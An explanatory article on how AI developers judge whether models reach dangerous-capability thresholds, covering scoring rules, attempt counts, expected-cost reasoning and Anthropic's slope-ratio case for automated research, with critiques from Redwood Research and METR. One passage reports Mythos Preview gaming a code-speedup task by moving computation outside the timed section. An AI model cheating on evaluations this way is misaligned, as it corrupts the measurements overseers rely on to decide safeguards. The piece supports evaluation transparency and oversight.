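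## What result should count as reaching a dangerous-capability threshold?

AI developers also use test results and trends to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government has said such safeguards are needed. The threshold is usually a description in words, such as the ability to significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, so someone has to decide which test results would show that a model has reached it.

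Suppose a suite of hacking tasks has 10 for beginners, 7 of intermediate difficulty and 3 for experts.

| | Beginner (10) | Intermediate (7) | Expert (3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Model H | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 of 20 (75%) |

If the threshold concerns expert-level attacks, only model H has shown the ability. The two models have the same average score, so no cut-off on the average can separate them. A cut-off of 70% flags both, and one of 80% clears both. A score above 85% would guarantee at least one expert success, because only 17 of the 20 tasks are easier, but a cut-off there would miss model H.

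A real security test has the same ambiguity. CAISI used ExploitBench in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, and awards up to 16 marks per flaw for steps ranging from reproducing a crash to taking full control. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the marks. It could have earned three or four for every flaw or, much more worryingly, all 16 for about nine flaws and nothing for the rest.

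### Four competing rules

One rule is to set a cut-off for the average score. The average uses every result, so a single lucky success has little effect, and the developer can fix the cut-off before testing. Anthropic uses such cut-offs as warning signs in biology. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the cut-off for two long virology tasks is 0.80. On the first task, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 0.79 and Mythos Preview scored 0.81. The two models fell on opposite sides of the cut-off, although a difference of 0.02 hardly changes the danger.

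Another rule is to treat the threshold as reached when a model succeeds at any expert-level task, since an attacker may need only one success. The UK AI Security Institute publishes results that suit this rule. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives an average success rate of 50% on apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about 10% in early 2024. It separately reports that 2025 saw the first model able to complete expert-level tasks, which usually require a person to have more than ten years of experience.

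The number of attempts affects how often this rule raises the alarm. The table applies the rule to the three expert tasks in the example, assuming independent attempts.

| Model's chance of success per attempt | Alarm with one attempt per task | Alarm with ten attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 45% |
| 20% | 49% | 99.9% |

With one attempt per task, the rule misses the stronger model half the time. With ten attempts, it almost always catches that model but also flags the weaker one nearly half the time. A 2% chance of success may be a real danger if an attacker can retry easily and unnoticed, but it matters less if a failed attempt alerts the defenders. A faulty grader can also trigger the rule, so someone should check the successful attempt before anyone acts on it.

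Anthropic applied a version of this rule when ten biologists with PhDs used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. It would have counted even one plan as notable if graders had judged that the model substantially improved the plan and that someone could credibly carry it out. No plan met that standard. But if 5% of such biologists could produce a plan that did with the model's help, a trial of ten would find none about 60% of the time.

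A rule-out test measures an ability that any dangerous model would need. If a model fails, the developer can conclude that it is below the threshold, but a pass doesn't show that it is above. OpenAI used this logic in its system cards of late 2025, when it tested models on hacking competitions, known software flaws and simulated networks. It said that excelling at all three was necessary but not sufficient for its "High" level of cyber ability. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It had done the same in biology with ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

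Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below the dangerous level to leave a margin. In November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in its older set of security tests but had completed none of the 13 in a newer, harder set. It judged that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the dangerous level. A reader who saw only one of these results would have thought the model was either close to the limit of what could be tested or harmless.

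Rule-out tests stop working when models pass them. Anthropic ran 35 challenges from Cybench, a set of hacking competition tasks, and Mythos Preview solved each one in all ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that the test was no longer informative enough and turned to realistic work such as exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser. Even there, a high success rate did not show a broad range of ability. Anthropic ran 250 trials from 50 starting points, and almost every success used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, the model still succeeded with others.

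That leaves expert judgment, since experts can consider how a model reached its answers and where it went wrong. Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to rate how much Mythos Preview would help someone plan a biological or chemical attack, on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic would have treated the model as plausibly able to help create novel weapons if at least a third of the experts, and at least three, had given it a 4. The median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4.

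Writing the rule down this way makes the judgment easier to check, but experts can still disagree widely. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, two chemistry experts rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0.

### What each mistake costs

A false alarm can delay a useful model or keep it from people who would use it for defence or medicine. If false alarms are frequent, people may also stop taking alarms seriously. A missed alarm means a developer releases a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

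If p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a missed one, the developer should act when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If a missed alarm is 19 times as harmful as a false one, the developer should act once the probability that the model has crossed the threshold reaches 5%. A developer who doesn't think the model has crossed it may still put the probability at 40%, so that belief would be a poor reason to do nothing.

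Developers sometimes act on this reasoning without declaring a threshold crossed. Anthropic says it is hard to know whether its models can significantly help a person with basic training make known weapons, so it applies the safeguards required at that threshold anyway. In September it decided that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the higher threshold, for novel weapons, but still restricted access to some of the model's biology abilities. It also withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability, although its safety policy did not require this. A false alarm does less harm when the response is only a partial measure, so a developer can reasonably take such measures at a lower probability that the model is dangerous.

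### Anthropic's slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed a threshold for automating research. The company feared a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Under its policy, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automating research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

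Anthropic had previously used a suite of research tasks to rule out that a model had reached the threshold, with cut-offs expressed in hours of expert work. Mythos Preview passed the eight-hour cut-off on every task that had one, and the 40-hour cut-off on two of the three tasks that had one. In one task, speeding up a piece of code, a 300-fold speed-up counted as 40 hours of work, and the model achieved 399-fold. It also found two new ways to cheat, including moving the computation outside the timed part of the program. Anthropic excluded the invalid runs, but the suite could no longer show that the model was below the threshold.

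The company therefore measured the pace of progress directly. It built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then took the following steps:

1. Keep only the Anthropic models that set a new record on the index.
2. Choose one of the three models before Mythos Preview as a breakpoint.
3. Fit one line to the scores before the breakpoint and another to those after it.
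4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.

A ratio of 2 means that the index is rising twice as fast as before. Anthropic's three breakpoints gave ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

The range is so wide because the later line is based on very few models, so the same jump can give a ratio above or below 2 depending on when the line starts. Anthropic has since put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year. If the later line starts on that trend six months before Mythos Preview, the old trend predicts a gain of 6.8 points and the actual gain is 12.6, for a ratio of 1.9. If it starts only two months before, the predicted gain is 2.3 points and the actual gain is 8.1, for a ratio of 3.6.

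Anthropic had intended the measurement as another rule-out test. If general progress had not sped up, AI could not be speeding it up. Once the ratio showed an acceleration, the company needed other evidence about the cause. It gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of progress:

1. **Human research explained the gains.** The people involved said in interviews that they had made the key advances without significant help from AI.
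2. **The ratio looks backward.** Any acceleration before April came from earlier models, so it did not show what Mythos Preview would contribute.
3. **Faster work is not equally faster progress.** Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power to test ideas. Anthropic estimated that overall progress had less than doubled, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times as much uplift.
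4. **Early success stories shrank.** Staff had credited the model with several major research contributions, which turned out to be smaller or to owe more to people.

Anthropic's main reason was instead its experience of using the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools.

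Anthropic acknowledged weaknesses in this case. It could not publish the details of the human advances, which it called its most direct evidence. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely, and a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could have changed the score. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### Objections to the four reasons

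The AI safety group Redwood Research criticises the second and third reasons in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. On the second, it argues that if weaker models had already sped up research, we should expect a stronger one to speed it up more. This is right, so we can't dismiss the backward-looking ratio just because it describes earlier models. The argument for waiting is stronger if human research caused the acceleration, but then it rests entirely on the first reason.

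On the third, Redwood objects that "four times as productive" could mean several things. A person might finish current tasks four times faster with AI, yet many of those tasks may only be worth doing because AI makes them cheap. Redwood therefore uses a stricter definition, the factor by which employees without AI would have to work faster to get the same benefit. Its rough formula for the effect of a factor X on overall progress is:

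Speed of progress = 2/3 × X^0.55 + 1/3

The exponent reflects that computing power for experiments stays the same. The final third is progress from larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. A factor of 4 gives about 1.75 times the old pace, which is close to Anthropic's threshold. Doubling the pace takes a factor of about 5.3. Anthropic's estimate implies a factor near 40.

Redwood's own low-confidence guess for X was 1.55, which implies only about 1.2 times the old pace, so Redwood did not argue that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The dispute was about whether the published evidence could show that Anthropic had not crossed it, since readers did not know what the survey had asked or how much Anthropic trusted the answer.

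METR (2026) found similar faults in Anthropic's argument about its earlier models. Anthropic's survey was small, its questions were coarse, and the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk from these models was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

### What happened after April

The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only about one point above the old trend, within the margin of error. This supports the view that Mythos Preview was a single jump. But Opus 4.7 couldn't lower the slope ratio, because the method counts only models that set a new high score, and it did not beat Mythos Preview.

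Anthropic kept using the index. Its July card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on the AECI trajectory and another on internal measures. In September it gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 162.0, with a 95% interval of 158.2 to 169.0. That interval is as wide as nine and a half months of progress at the pace before Mythos Preview. Anthropic again judged that the model had not crossed the research threshold, because it saw no "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration" and did not consider the model close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. The April definition did not require the acceleration to be sustained. Anthropic also acknowledged early signs of a possible acceleration.

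By then, METR, an outside group, was examining the company's private evidence. Its staff spent eleven weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they estimated AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

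*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the increase over the old pace, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). This is below Anthropic's threshold of 2, but METR's interval gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4, which includes the threshold.

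METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. This view is consistent with a central estimate below 2, because an early warning threshold should be sensitive to plausible values and not only to the most likely one.

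The cause of the acceleration is still disputed. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and that Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may have adopted the same training methods later, in which case AI assistance need not explain the change. METR also thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. Its all-developer figure of 1.4 is consistent with either explanation.

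In November, Anthropic again judged that a model, this time Mythos 5.2, had not reached the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected strongly, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier. METR (2026) had tested the model before release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, though METR was uncertain. That finding bears on the part of the threshold about replacing researchers, but a model could fall short of that part and still double the pace of progress.

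### What outsiders need to check such a decision

A developer should state its rule before testing, including the statistic, the cut-off, the number of attempts and what it will do if the model reaches the cut-off. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision on novel biological weapons but asked what higher number would have changed it. A developer should also explain any change to its rule. In April, Anthropic's "high concern" level on a DNA-screening test required a model to evade every screening method for at least one of ten pathogens. In September, it required a model to do so for all ten. The later rule is much harder to trigger, and a reader who compared only the verdicts would not notice the change.

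The results should come with counts for each tier and the test conditions. CAISI, for example, disclosed that it had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. A low score offers little reassurance if the model refused to answer or ran out of time.

To check a slope ratio, outsiders need the score, interval and release date of every model on the line, and the result for each breakpoint. Anthropic says anyone can reproduce its method from public benchmark scores, but its own figures also use private ones. Publishing a second version based only on public scores would let others check whether the private benchmarks changed the answer. To check a survey result, outsiders need the exact question, the number of people asked and the full spread of answers.

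Some evidence will have to stay private. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers catch up. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, but they know that someone outside the company has seen it and how much of the conclusion depends on it.

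Even when the evidence is secret, a developer can publish its estimate and its uncertainty. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had considerably sped up its research, but said the pace had not yet doubled. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording matched the central estimate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the company thought it was to its own threshold.
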